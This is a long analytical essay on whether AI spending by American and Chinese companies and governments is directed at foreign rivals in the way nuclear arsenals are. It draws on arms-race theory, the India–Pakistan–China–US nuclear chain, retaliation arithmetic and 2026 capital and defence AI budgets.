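# Whether AI investments are directed at rivals the way nuclear warheads are

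## What does it mean to say that an investment is directed at a rival?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat has to be addressed to someone, so nuclear-armed states usually explain the number and type of their weapons by the enemies they have to deter. Politicians, soldiers and journalists now talk about artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms. "AI arms race" was already a catchphrase when Paul Scharre criticised it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Three years later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended acquiring AI with general human-level ability through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the recommendation among the signs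 that belief in a race has taken hold in the United States. People who talk this way assume that money spent on AI, like money spent on warheads, is directed at an enemy. That may sometimes be true, but "directed at" has several meanings, and an investment can be directed at a rival in one sense without being directed at it in the others.

Suppose a government buys a missile that moves between hiding places on a truck, because its generals expect a particular neighbour to open a war by striking their fixed launchers. The missile adds to the government's second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and still retaliate. The government plainly has an enemy in mind. The connection to a rival is less clear when a company builds a data centre to sell AI services to banks, hospitals and game studios. The government may have hurried the building permits because a foreign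 rival was building faster, the company may lease a floor to the army, and a foreign general may worry about the data centre whatever its owners intended.

An investment can be called rival-directed if its amount or content would change when a particular rival state's capability changed and everything else stayed the same. Let I(R, X) be the investment, where R is the rival's capability and X is everything else that bears on the decision, such as customers, the price of chips and the next election. The investment is rival-directed if I(R₁, X) differs from I(R₀, X) for some plausible change in capability from R₀ to R₁. For example, if the neighbour could not destroy launchers, the truck would lose most of its purpose, since a fixed launcher would be cheaper. The data centre, however, would keep its customers even if a foreign rival's AI industry disappeared, and might gain some.

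An investment can be partly directed at a rival. If a tenth of it is made only because of a subsidy meant to keep ahead of another country, then that tenth is directed at a rival. The rival also has to be a state. A company that builds because a domestic competitor has built is racing, but it is not responding to foreign capabilities.

The question is harder for AI than for missiles because AI is a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy. Compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, is also general-purpose, so a bank and an army can use the same machines. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish so that anyone with enough compute, including a rival, can download and run them.

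### Cause, size, design and effect

Saying that an investment is directed at a rival may mean that the rival prompted it (cause), that the rival's forces determined how much was spent (size), that it works mainly against that rival (design), or that it leaves the rival less secure (effect). All four tend to be true of the truck-borne missile, which may be why people who think about nuclear weapons seldom separate them. Naval history has clear cases where only some of them are true, and several appear in *Arms Races* (1958), by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington.

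The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, and Huntington could see no other power whose actions explained the buildup. That navy still destroyed two Spanish squadrons in 1898, so the investment affected Spain even though Spain had not caused it.

At the height of its empire, Britain set its number of capital ships, the big-gun vessels that fought fleet actions, by the size of other powers' navies, and its number of cruisers by the needs of its scattered empire. A rival's new shipbuilding programme would have changed the number of capital ships but, at least on the official reasoning, not the number of cruisers.

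According to Huntington, American airpower policy in 1956 aimed for a "sufficiency of airpower" that could devastate the Soviet Union in an all-out war, however many aircraft the Soviet Union had. More Soviet bombers would not, in principle, have changed the requirement, but better Soviet air defences presumably would have. So the counterfactual test has to specify which of the rival's capabilities changes, as well as who the rival is.

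In the naval race between Chile and Argentina around 1900, each country bought warships because the other did and compared the fleets by tonnage, so both the reason for the purchases and their size depended on the rival. But according to *Rulers, Guns, and Money*, a history of the arms trade, the two governments were competing for prestige, and chose warships because nothing else they could buy was so conspicuous. No vital interest was at stake, and the foreign banks that had lent the money could press both sides to stop.

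A state reacts to what it believes about its rival. In 1909 the British government wrongly suspected that Germany was building battleships faster than it had announced, and authorised four extra ships of the new Dreadnought type. In 1914 Germany estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than the German army, while France estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than the French. R in the formula therefore has to stand for the capability the investor thinks the rival has, and an investment can be thoroughly rival-directed even if the rival has done nothing.

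The counterfactual test covers an investment's cause, size and design. It leaves out effect, because a state can make another less secure without considering it. Effect still matters because it influences what the other state does next. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the "security dilemma" its standard definition in 1978: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. In "The Arms Race Phenomenon" (1971), the strategist Colin Gray wrote that a competitor will probably be unable to ignore an opponent's build-up just because it seems driven by domestic concerns. An undirected investment can therefore lead another state to make one that is directed at the first.

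### What counts as an arms race

"Arms race" is a narrower idea than rival-directed investment. Huntington defined it as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The definition centers on reciprocity, meaning that each side consciously bases the quantity or quality of its arms on the other's. If every state pursued an absolute goal, such as a fixed number of ships, there could be no arms races. Huntington also warned against taking official reasons at face value, because a state closely involved in a balance of power that announces an absolute goal is often hiding a relative one from its rivals or from itself.

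Gray's definition of an arms race requires parties who know that they are antagonists, who shape their forces with the aim of fighting or deterring one another, and who rapidly increase or improve those forces. It therefore includes how the forces are designed, which Huntington treated more loosely. Gray also noted that the parties need not be states, citing the Ulster and Irish Volunteers, who armed against each other between 1910 and 1914.

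Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which Scharre quotes at length, requires two or more nations to show "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in military spending. The growth must come from the competition itself and not from domestic forces, and the nations must have closely interdependent foreign and defence policies and roughly comparable capabilities. Wallace took 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as the normal growth of defence budgets. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 per cent, a little over seven years at 10 per cent, and about three years at 25 per cent.

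To test whether races lead to war, Wallace multiplied the two sides' smoothed growth rates together, so that joint growth would score higher than one-sided growth. Rates of 10 and 10 give 100, while 20 and 1 give only 20. On this index, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one. The result drew heavy criticism. According to Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), critics faulted both the index and the choice of disputes.

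The index has a different weakness as a test of direction. It measures whether two budgets grew fast at the same time, so two states that independently bought the same new technology would score as high as two that were matching each other's purchases. The index cannot exclude such a case, although Wallace's wording does. It can also miss spending that is directed at a rival, because a small nuclear force that grows by 3 per cent a year can be aimed entirely at a rival and never come near the threshold. Scharre's finding that military AI spending is too small to qualify as an arms race therefore leaves open whether that spending is directed at rivals.

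In a 1982 essay republished by NIPP (2021), an American defence research institute, Gray was still complaining that scholars had not solved the problem of identifying cases. States that think they may one day fight each other naturally pay attention to their relative strength, so almost any serious rivalry involves some competition in arms.

### Why states build

Scholars usually offer three explanations of a military build-up, which the political scientist Barry Buzan put in their familiar form. *The Arms Race in Asia* (Tan 2013) summarises them. The action-reaction model attributes the build-up to competition between states, and the domestic structure model to pressures from the state's own politics and institutions. According to the third model, the technological imperative, every state keeps modernising because technology keeps advancing and nobody can be sure what others will do with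 the next invention. Buzan kept the term "arms racing" for the extreme end of a spectrum, with ordinary upkeep of the military status quo at the other end and a grey area between.

The models imply different answers to the counterfactual question. A programme explained by action and reaction should shrink when the rival falls back, while one that exists to keep a shipyard open should not. The technological imperative is harder to classify because it involves fear of rivals in general. A state that modernises in case somebody gains an edge would carry on if any one competitor dropped out, so its spending is not rival-directed in the sense defined here. Buzan also held that fast innovation makes racing hard to distinguish from routine modernisation. If so, the distinction is especially hard to draw for AI, where a leading model may be out of date within months.

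SETA's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Dynamics* (2024), a book from a Turkish think tank, uses Buzan's three models as its framework for the rivalry between the United States and China. The models are difficult to tell apart in practice. Even for missiles and ships, Gray thought it extremely hard to separate decisions made for their effect on an opponent from those made for domestic reasons. In *Explaining Contemporary Asian Military Modernization* (2021), Sheryn Lee objects that the arms-race literature hardly tries to separate them and treats nearly every purchase as competitive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) raises the same doubt about AI, treating it as a real question whether a competition is reciprocal or "just parallel modernization".

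### Chains of rivals

So far each case has involved two rivals. A chain of rivals is a series of states in which each arms partly in response to the next, so that a change at one end can affect the other. In the standard nuclear example, which is the subject of a Brookings Institution study, Pakistan responds to India, India to both Pakistan and China, and China to India and the United States.

A change passes along a chain of rivals only to the extent that each country responds to the one before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that India adds one warhead for every two that China adds, and Pakistan adds one for every two that India adds. A hundred new Chinese warheads then lead to fifty Indian ones and twenty-five Pakistani ones. If India did not respond to China at all, the Chinese warheads would not lead to any Pakistani ones through this chain, however much Pakistan feared India for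 other reasons. Four countries do not form a chain just because they all spend more in the same year. Huntington called the idea of a "general" arms race a fallacy for much the same reason. He argued that either the states are not reacting to one another, or the race is a sum of separate two-state antagonisms. Evidence for a chain therefore has to show, for each pair of countries, that one is responding to the other.

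Huntington thought that a country generally cannot afford to run two arms races at once, against two powers and in two kinds of force. Germany stopped expanding its army when it began competing with the British navy, and resumed in 1912 once the naval race had slowed. India, which has a rival on either side, can partly avoid this problem with nuclear weapons because the same kind of force deters both.

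### The nuclear comparison in AI research

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that apply nuclear ideas to AI, on subjects from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project to the regulation of reactors. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military applications. The usual reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. James Lewis makes the popular version of this argument for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, writing that AI is a software tool built mostly by businesses pursuing revenue and market share.

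Hatz nonetheless defends the comparison. Nuclear history offers a developed vocabulary for strategic competition, examples of policies that failed, and a record of governments seriously discussing radical proposals such as international control of the technology. These are useful even if AI does not resemble a bomb. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the security dilemma of nuclear rivals with the uncertainty of a patent race in a 2022 model, and found particular danger when the competitors are closely matched.

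Hatz reviewed only works that draw explicitly on the nuclear record and make recommendations for AI, so it is not surprising that they treat the record as useful. Their agreement that AI competition is not an arms race is more persuasive, because it comes from the people with the most reason to see a likeness, although Hatz relies mainly on one 2019 work for this point. The argument behind it, that AI is not a weapon, concerns what the money buys and leaves open whether the spending is directed at a rival, meaning whether a government would spend less if its rival fell behind.

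*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives a reason to think that some governments would invest in AI because of a particular rival. The mere possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself from human-level ability to far beyond it might set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. A state that feared such a jump by one particular rival would have a rival-directed reason to build data centres, even if all of them were used to serve banks.

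## How closely are nuclear arsenals sized against named enemies?

Nuclear arsenals are only partly sized against named enemies. In force sizing, a state calculates how many weapons it needs from the targets it wants to threaten and the losses it expects, and an enemy can change the result. But the calculation leaves a good deal to the government's discretion, and governments also build warheads for reasons unrelated to targets. People who contrast AI spending with nuclear spending tend to assume that a state works out what would deter its enemy and builds that much.

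### The arithmetic of retaliation

Suppose a state wants only to be able to hit back. It has W warheads and wants to destroy T targets after an enemy has struck first. If a share s of the warheads survives the attack, the state has W × s left. Some missiles will fail, so only a share r of the survivors will work. Enemy defences will stop some of those, and a share p will get through. The number of warheads that arrive is then W × s × r × p. If one warhead is enough for each target, this number has to equal T, which gives

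W = T / (s × r × p)

Consider a hypothetical state that needs to hit 50 targets with one warhead each. Half its warheads would survive a first strike, 80 per cent of the survivors would work, and 80 per cent of those would get past the enemy's defences. Only 32 per cent would therefore arrive (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the state needs 50 / 0.32, or about 157 warheads. If the enemy adds no warheads but improves its missile defence, so that 40 per cent get through instead of 80, the requirement doubles to about 313.

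The enemy can affect everything on the right-hand side except reliability, which depends on the state's own engineers. Missile defences lower p. More accurate missiles lower s, and so would better ways of finding launchers, including AI that helps to locate hidden missiles. A missile carrying several independently aimed warheads is especially threatening because it can destroy missiles in as many as ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An attacker can also use conventional weapons, as India did during the fighting of May 2025 when it struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. T seldom changes for a state that aims at cities, but a state that aims at missile silos has to add a target whenever the enemy digs a new silo. In the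 invented case, each extra target requires about three more warheads.

The formula does not include the size of the enemy's arsenal, which matters only if it lets the enemy destroy more of the retaliating force or gives that force more targets. A state that kept all its missiles on submarines nobody could find might need no more of them even if its enemy doubled its stockpile. A policy of retaliation, like the American airpower goal of 1956, therefore gives a state no reason to match its enemy weapon for weapon.

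A state can also respond to a new threat without adding warheads. If all its missiles could survive an attack instead of half, the original 157 would be enough despite the improved defence. It might buy submarines or trucks to carry the missiles, or satellites that detect an attack early enough for it to launch before the enemy's missiles land. The US Defense Department believes China is pursuing the satellite option. Kristensen and Korda report its assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an approaching intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Such spending can be directed entirely at a rival without changing the number of warheads.

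The formula also gives only the number of warheads needed on average. A state with 157 warheads would expect to hit 50 targets but would fall short nearly half the time. If each warhead succeeded or failed independently, a planner who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of hitting all 50 would need about a fifth more warheads. But a radar that works better than expected works better against every missile, so a nervous planner could justify a far larger margin. Two governments facing the same enemy could therefore reach very different totals without either making a mistake.

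When a state has two enemies, the number of warheads it needs depends on whether it expects to fight both at once. Suppose one enemy has 50 targets worth threatening and the other has 30, and that the same shares of warheads survive, work and get through against each. A state that expects to face them one at a time needs 157 warheads, since a force that can deter the first can also deter the second. A state that expects to fight both at once needs 250. In the first case, the smaller enemy could disappear without changing the total, so by the counterfactual test the size of the arsenal is directed only at the larger one, even if the generals worry about both.

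### The Brookings study of the chain

Einhorn and Sidhu (2017), in *The Strategic Chain*, examined whether such decisions in one country affect those in the next. For their Brookings Institution project, one scholar from each of Pakistan, India, China and the United States wrote a paper on his country's enemies and nuclear doctrine. Former officials, officers and scholars from the four countries then met at three workshops in 2016, speaking for themselves and not for their governments. The organisers left Russia out, partly to keep the project manageable.

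They concluded that the chain of rivalries linking Pakistan, India, China and the United States makes restraint harder. Pakistan is unlikely to limit its programmes unless India does, and China may resist limits while the United States remains free to develop the weapons China fears. India connects the two ends of the chain because it is reluctant to accept limits with Pakistan that would also restrict what it can do about China.

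The study's main example begins with American missile defences and conventional prompt global strike, a programme for fast, accurate, long-range weapons without nuclear warheads. China might copy these weapons or try to counter them, India might then react to China, and Pakistan to India. This is the expert judgment of workshop participants, who measured none of it. They described what "could" happen and did not estimate how many Chinese warheads an American interceptor might lead to, or how many Indian warheads might follow. The organisers had settled on the idea of a chain before they invited anyone, and they cited senior people's willingness to attend three meetings as one sign of its value. They asked whether ties to third countries or other factors prevent two rivals from showing restraint, but did not separate the two in their conclusions.

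The four national papers are more informative because they let a reader check one link at a time. The link from the United States to China is the best supported. Zhao Tong, who wrote the Chinese paper, counted about 200 Chinese warheads, only a fraction of them on missiles able to reach the continental United States. Very few of those might survive an American first strike, and even a small missile defence might stop the rest, which corresponds to low values of s and p in the retaliation formula. Zhao added that accurate conventional weapons might destroy the truck-borne missiles on which China increasingly relied, and that worries about these weapons and about missile defence had been driving Chinese investment.

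Matthew Kroenig, the American author, argued that the same programmes were not aimed at the strategic balance with China and would not meaningfully affect it. Zhao and Kroenig may both be right about their own side's thinking. If Washington builds a missile defence with North Korea in mind, Beijing still has to consider whether the system could intercept Chinese missiles.

Even here, the enemy explains only part of the build-up. Some of the Chinese experts Zhao cites say China was content for decades with "uncertain retaliation", a force too small to guarantee that any warhead would get through but large enough that no attacker could be sure of destroying it all. A government that thinks this way is not solving for W. Zhao wrote that China was now moving towards assured retaliation, and that a major reason was that its economy had grown and it could afford to. That reason would apply even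 if American capabilities had not changed.

### Responses that did not come

The other links are weaker. Pakistan introduced short-range nuclear missiles for use against an invading army and increased its warhead production. India responded to neither, according to Rajesh Rajagopalan, the study's Indian author. He put the growth of India's stockpile at three or four warheads a year and saw no sign that it would speed up. He explained that India sees almost no military use for nuclear weapons except to prevent a nuclear attack.

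The retaliation formula can account for India's inaction. A Pakistani missile meant for tanks near the border does not destroy Indian warheads, stop them in flight or add to the list of cities India might threaten, so it gives India no reason to build more. The inaction is therefore evidence against the idea that India matches Pakistan, but not against the idea that it sizes its force for retaliation. It fits the chain poorly either way, because a Pakistani build-up had little effect on India's.

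Pakistan's build-up is plainly a response to India, but largely to India's army. In the Pakistani paper, Syed Muhammad Ali wrote that Pakistan was relying more on nuclear weapons because the gap in conventional forces was growing. India had spent four times as much as Pakistan on defence in 1998 and was spending almost seven times as much when he wrote. Pakistan built the short-range Nasr missile, first tested in 2011, to deter the sudden, shallow invasion that Indian officers had discussed under the name "Cold Start". The Indian government disavowed that doctrine, and Rajagopalan doubted that it ever had the necessary political support. A chain of responses that includes only warheads would leave out Pakistan's response to India's army, but adding conventional forces makes the chain much harder to trace back to China or the United States.

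The two South Asian authors, Rajagopalan and Ali, disagree about which country first responded to the other. Rajagopalan describes India as a reluctant nuclear power that Pakistan forced to act in the 1980s. Ali argues that Pakistan was reacting to India's first nuclear test in 1974, which India carried out without any direct threat from Pakistan or China. Each account presents the author's own country as the one that reacted. If Ali is right, India's early programme was not directed at a rival, even though Pakistan reacted to it.

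China's response to India is the weakest link in the chain the study describes. Zhao wrote that China had long paid little attention to the nuclear competition between India and Pakistan, and that India's long-range missiles and submarines had only begun to cause concern. Almost everything he said about the survival of Chinese forces dealt with the United States.

### Whom a missile is for

A missile's range is some clue to its purpose. Pakistan's Shaheen III can fly 2,750 kilometres, which is enough, according to Ali, to reach all Indian territory, including the most distant islands. In 2015 Khalid Kidwai, who had directed Pakistan's nuclear planning for over 15 years, said that Pakistan did not need a longer range. This is probably about as closely as any weapon can be matched to one enemy, although the missile could also reach targets the same distance to the west.

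It is harder to tell which country India's missiles are meant for. Ali argued that the most accurate and operationally ready of them were better suited to use against Pakistan than against China, which he took as evidence that India's talk of China was misleading. Rajagopalan thought the force could not yet do what it was meant to do. India had started paying much more attention to China after 1998, but its missiles still could not reach all of China from southern India, and those on its only missile submarine could not reach China from the Bay of Bengal.

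Later developments partly support Rajagopalan. India has since fielded the Agni-V, a longer-range missile that can carry several warheads, and expects to replace the short-range missile on its submarines with a longer-range one. Kristensen and Korda conclude that over the past decade India has put more resources into weapons that appear to be meant for China, while its planning remains heavily influenced by Pakistan. It remains unclear how many warheads India keeps for each country, and it may not divide them this way.

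Planners can assign a warhead to another target or move it to another compatible missile. India and Pakistan store nearly all their warheads away from the missiles that would carry them. France has reduced the number of warheads on some submarine missiles to make its targeting more flexible, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group. China, India and Pakistan have missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A country under attack might not know which kind was coming, let alone whether the weapon was originally built for use against another enemy.

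Prestige and domestic politics also affect what states build. Zhao wrote that China sometimes developed nuclear technologies simply to master them, because its leaders believed after a century of foreign invasion and humiliation that they must not fall behind other powers. Rajagopalan noted that India's 1998 tests had raised its status, and Ali called Pakistan's programme a "sacred national trust". Kristensen and Korda list ageing equipment, media hype and corporate lobbying among the usual causes of nuclear modernisation, although they think the most important may be the wish to keep a secure second strike as adversaries improve their own forces. Waste can also raise spending on weapons built with enemies in mind. America's new Sentinel missile will cost about 81 per cent more than first projected because of poor contractor performance and unrealistic estimates, and the government had dismissed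 alternatives that looked viable and potentially far cheaper.

### Current stockpiles and declared enemies

Kristensen and Korda compiled SIPRI's estimates for each January, which cover warheads available for military use. The estimates exclude about 1,342 retired American warheads awaiting dismantling.

| Country | Stockpile, 2025 | Stockpile, 2026 | Deployed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
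| China | 600 | 620 | 34 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |

Kristensen and colleagues give the same stockpiles for early 2026, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two publications have the same lead authors. They warn that the figures for India and Pakistan are very uncertain, because neither those governments nor Western ones publish any. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported in September that the Federation of American Scientists still put India's total at around 190 warheads, with more than 160 meant for launchers already in service and others in production for new missiles.

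The countries are not matching each other's warhead numbers. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, which has more than three times as many as India. China's stockpile has roughly tripled since the 2015 estimate of about 200 that Zhao used. The American stockpile shrank slightly, from a declared 3,822 in September 2017 to about 3,700 now, so China's growth is hard to explain as a response to more American warheads. It could be a response to American missile defences and conventional weapons, or a result of China's greater wealth, and the totals are consistent with both.

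India and Pakistan have not expanded their arsenals as much as China has. China has added about 420 warheads since that estimate. If India had added one for every two of China's, it would have added 210, which is more than its entire arsenal. India's reaction slope, meaning the number of warheads it adds for each one China adds, must therefore have been below a half. It was probably far below, because India already had many of its warheads when China's expansion began. India has responded to China mainly by changing the kind of missile it builds. Pakistan's estimated stockpile did not grow in 2025, but a single year is too short to show much, because a government may take many years to turn a decision into warheads.

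These totals are a weak test of the sizing formula, because nearly any total would fit it. If 32 per cent of India's 190 warheads would arrive, India has enough for about 61 targets, and if only 16 per cent would, it has enough for about 30. Outsiders know neither the percentage nor the number of targets, and even planners can only guess at the percentage. The formula shows which of a rival's choices ought to matter, but it cannot show that those choices explain the size of a particular arsenal.

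Most official statements about nuclear forces don't name an enemy. China's defence ministry says its nuclear forces are meant to deter "other countries" from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world* quotes China's claim that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". This denial is hard to accept at face value when the force triples in about a decade, but a state that built only for retaliation could honestly make it.

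The United States is more willing to name countries, though in 2025 it did not publish a nuclear posture review, its main public statement of nuclear policy. Kroenig summarised its 2010 review as aiming for stable deterrence with both Russia and China, and regarded Russia as the more troublesome of the two. Much of the American arsenal therefore concerns Russia, which is outside the chain.

India does not officially identify its external enemies. It published the main points of its nuclear doctrine in 2003, centred on a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Rajagopalan had to infer who the enemies were from a remark by the country's defence secretary, who told a parliamentary committee that the armed forces had orders to dominate one country in a war and deter another. Rajagopalan took these to be Pakistan and China. He also noted that Indian officials had begun to consider the possibility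 of fighting both at once, which would mean adding together the warheads needed for each.

Only Pakistan has an arsenal with one openly acknowledged enemy, India, and that may be changing. Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement with Saudi Arabia in September 2025. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, suggested afterwards that the country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, though he reportedly also said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". If the first remark was accurate, warheads built to deter India may now also have to deter Saudi Arabia's enemies.

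## Who pays for AI, and would they stop if the rival did?

Companies pay for most AI and expect to earn the money back by selling it, whereas governments pay for all nuclear warheads and have no customers for them. People who reject the comparison with nuclear weapons often cite this difference to argue that AI spending would continue even if a foreign rival gave up on AI.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. At the end of October the four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion planned in January. They spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Not all of this is for AI. Of the $78.7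 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, for instance, $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing business.

Chinese companies spend far less. Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the same quarter, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the American figure, though it leaves out TikTok's owner ByteDance and other large investors.

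The Chinese government pays for a good part of the country's AI. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) cites a June 2025 estimate that China would invest $98 billion in AI that year, with about $56 billion, or 57 per cent, coming from the government. At their latest quarterly rate, Alibaba and Tencent alone would spend nearly $80 billion in a year, so the government's share has probably fallen.

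In the United States, the most visible public spending on AI is military. For fiscal year 2027, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, requested $58.5 billion for AI and a project to connect the services' sensors and weapons. According to Mondaq's *Understanding the Presidents FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, this includes $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing equipment and office work, $2.3 billion for two command systems and $2.2 billion for research. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists a separate $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them.

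| Spender | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | $720–740 billion | All planned capital spending |
| Alibaba and Tencent | July–September 2026 | About $20 billion | All capital spending |
| Chinese government | 2025 | About $56 billion | Estimated investment in AI |
| US Department of War | Fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | Requested for AI and joint command systems, partly for later years |

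The defence department's request for AI is 4.0 per cent of its total request of $1,450 billion, and about 8 per cent of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

### Is the defence share still too small for an arms race?

Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that no AI arms race existed, because AI made up so little of the defence budget. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the fiscal 2020 defence budget, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. Scharre thought this far too little to produce the growth of more than 10 per cent a year that Wallace had expected in an arms race. The new request is nearly twelve times the 2020 figure, and its share of the budget is nearly six times as large.

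Much of the increase comes from counting different things. Bloomberg counted only research and development, and the closest match in the new request is the $2.2 billion for research, or 0.15 per cent of the total. Bloomberg's figure covered AI-related research in general, while the $2.2 billion is a single item, so the comparison does not show that AI research has shrunk. The $46 billion for infrastructure is also meant to last several years. If the department spent it evenly over five, the yearly cost would be $9.2 billion and the defence share would drop from 4.0 to about 1.5 per cent.

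Congress may not approve the infrastructure money. All $46 billion is in a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Republicans to pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. President Trump called for the package again on 12 November (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). By then the Democrats had won the midterm elections, and McDougall (2026, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*) considered the package probably dead. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress had run out of time for it and expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion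 (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

The Senate's draft bill keeps nearly $69 billion of the package by moving it into an ordinary budget of about $1.1 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Newsroom America lists missile defence, drones and munitions as the priorities. Without the $46 billion, at most $12.5 billion of the AI request remains, or about 1.1 per cent of the Senate's total. Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds for the money Congress seems ready to spend.

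The conclusion also holds for the full request, although less clearly. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) would raise total defence spending by about 42 per cent, far above Wallace's threshold, but AI is not the main reason. The increase is about $430 billion, and the entire AI request is less than a seventh of that. Wallace also required a second state whose budget was growing abnormally fast because of the same rivalry.

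Some parts of the budget are growing at arms-race speed. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and requested $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Even the $3 billion that the Senate draft adds for the group would be 13 times its 2026 budget, though less than 0.3 per cent of defence spending. The infrastructure programme received nothing in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, so it has no growth rate. In 2020 these figures mostly showed the Pentagon buying research, but it now wants to own data centres with the same kind of chips that companies buy.

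Scharre also argued that adding private spending would make the label "arms race" less apt, because most private AI investment does not go into weapons. Most of it still does not. Bego puts all private investment in defence in 2025, whether or not it involved AI, at a little over $48 billion. The largest American technology companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

### What companies tell their investors

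The four American companies justified their spending by pointing to customers when they reported their results in October. Amazon told investors that businesses wanted to run both AI and ordinary computing on its cloud, and that it could grow by more than 40 per cent in 2027 and again in 2028. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Meta said its Muse AI was expensive to run but would become profitable as costs fell. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence by executives on these calls, found none from Amazon or Google.

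Chinese executives gave similar reasons. Alibaba attributed a 60 per cent rise in its capital spending to customer demand, more expensive chip components, growing use of AI agents and the timing of its purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI computing to pay for itself within three years, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company was building mainly to launch new AI businesses, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

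Executives' explanations are weak evidence of why their companies invest in AI, because they talk about revenue to shareholders and may well talk about China when they want something from Washington. Customer spending is better evidence. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48 per cent in a year, Google's more than doubled, and Alibaba's cloud sales to outside customers rose by 64 per cent. Few of these customers would leave if a foreign country stopped developing AI, and some foreign customers would need a new supplier.

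A rough calculation shows how much American spending might remain if China dropped out. Let P be the companies' capital spending, D the defence spending on AI, and a the share of P that depends on things the government does because of China. If all of D disappeared along with that share, the fraction left would be

(1 − a) × P / (P + D)

Take P as $730 billion. If D is the $12.5 billion that does not depend on the infrastructure money and a is zero, 98 per cent of the spending remains. If D is the full $58.5 billion and a is a tenth, 83 per cent remains. With the same D and a at a quarter, 69 per cent remains. These values of a are invented, and the results depend mostly on them. The assumptions about D exaggerate the effect of China's departure, because the Pentagon has other adversaries and would want AI for administrative work anyway.

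For China, the 2025 estimate suggests a larger effect. If the government had invested its $56 billion only because of the United States, 43 per cent of the investment would have remained without that money. The true figure is presumably higher, because a government that wants a richer economy has reason to fund AI even without a rival.

### Companies racing companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing to many of the same customers, and any that runs short of capacity risks losing orders to the others. Each therefore has a reason to build when its competitors do. This may well be a race, but the three companies would still have that reason to build if China's AI industry disappeared.

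Adding up spending by country hides competition within each country. The four American companies raised their quarterly spending by 84 per cent in a year and Alibaba raised its own by 60 per cent. Companies in both countries may be responding to the same growth in demand, and Alibaba also competes with Tencent, so these increases don't show that the two countries are matching each other. Companies also compete across borders. A cheap Chinese open-weight model might take customers from an American developer and lead that developer to spend more on a better model. That would be an ordinary response to a competitor, unless the Chinese developer owed its strength to its government.

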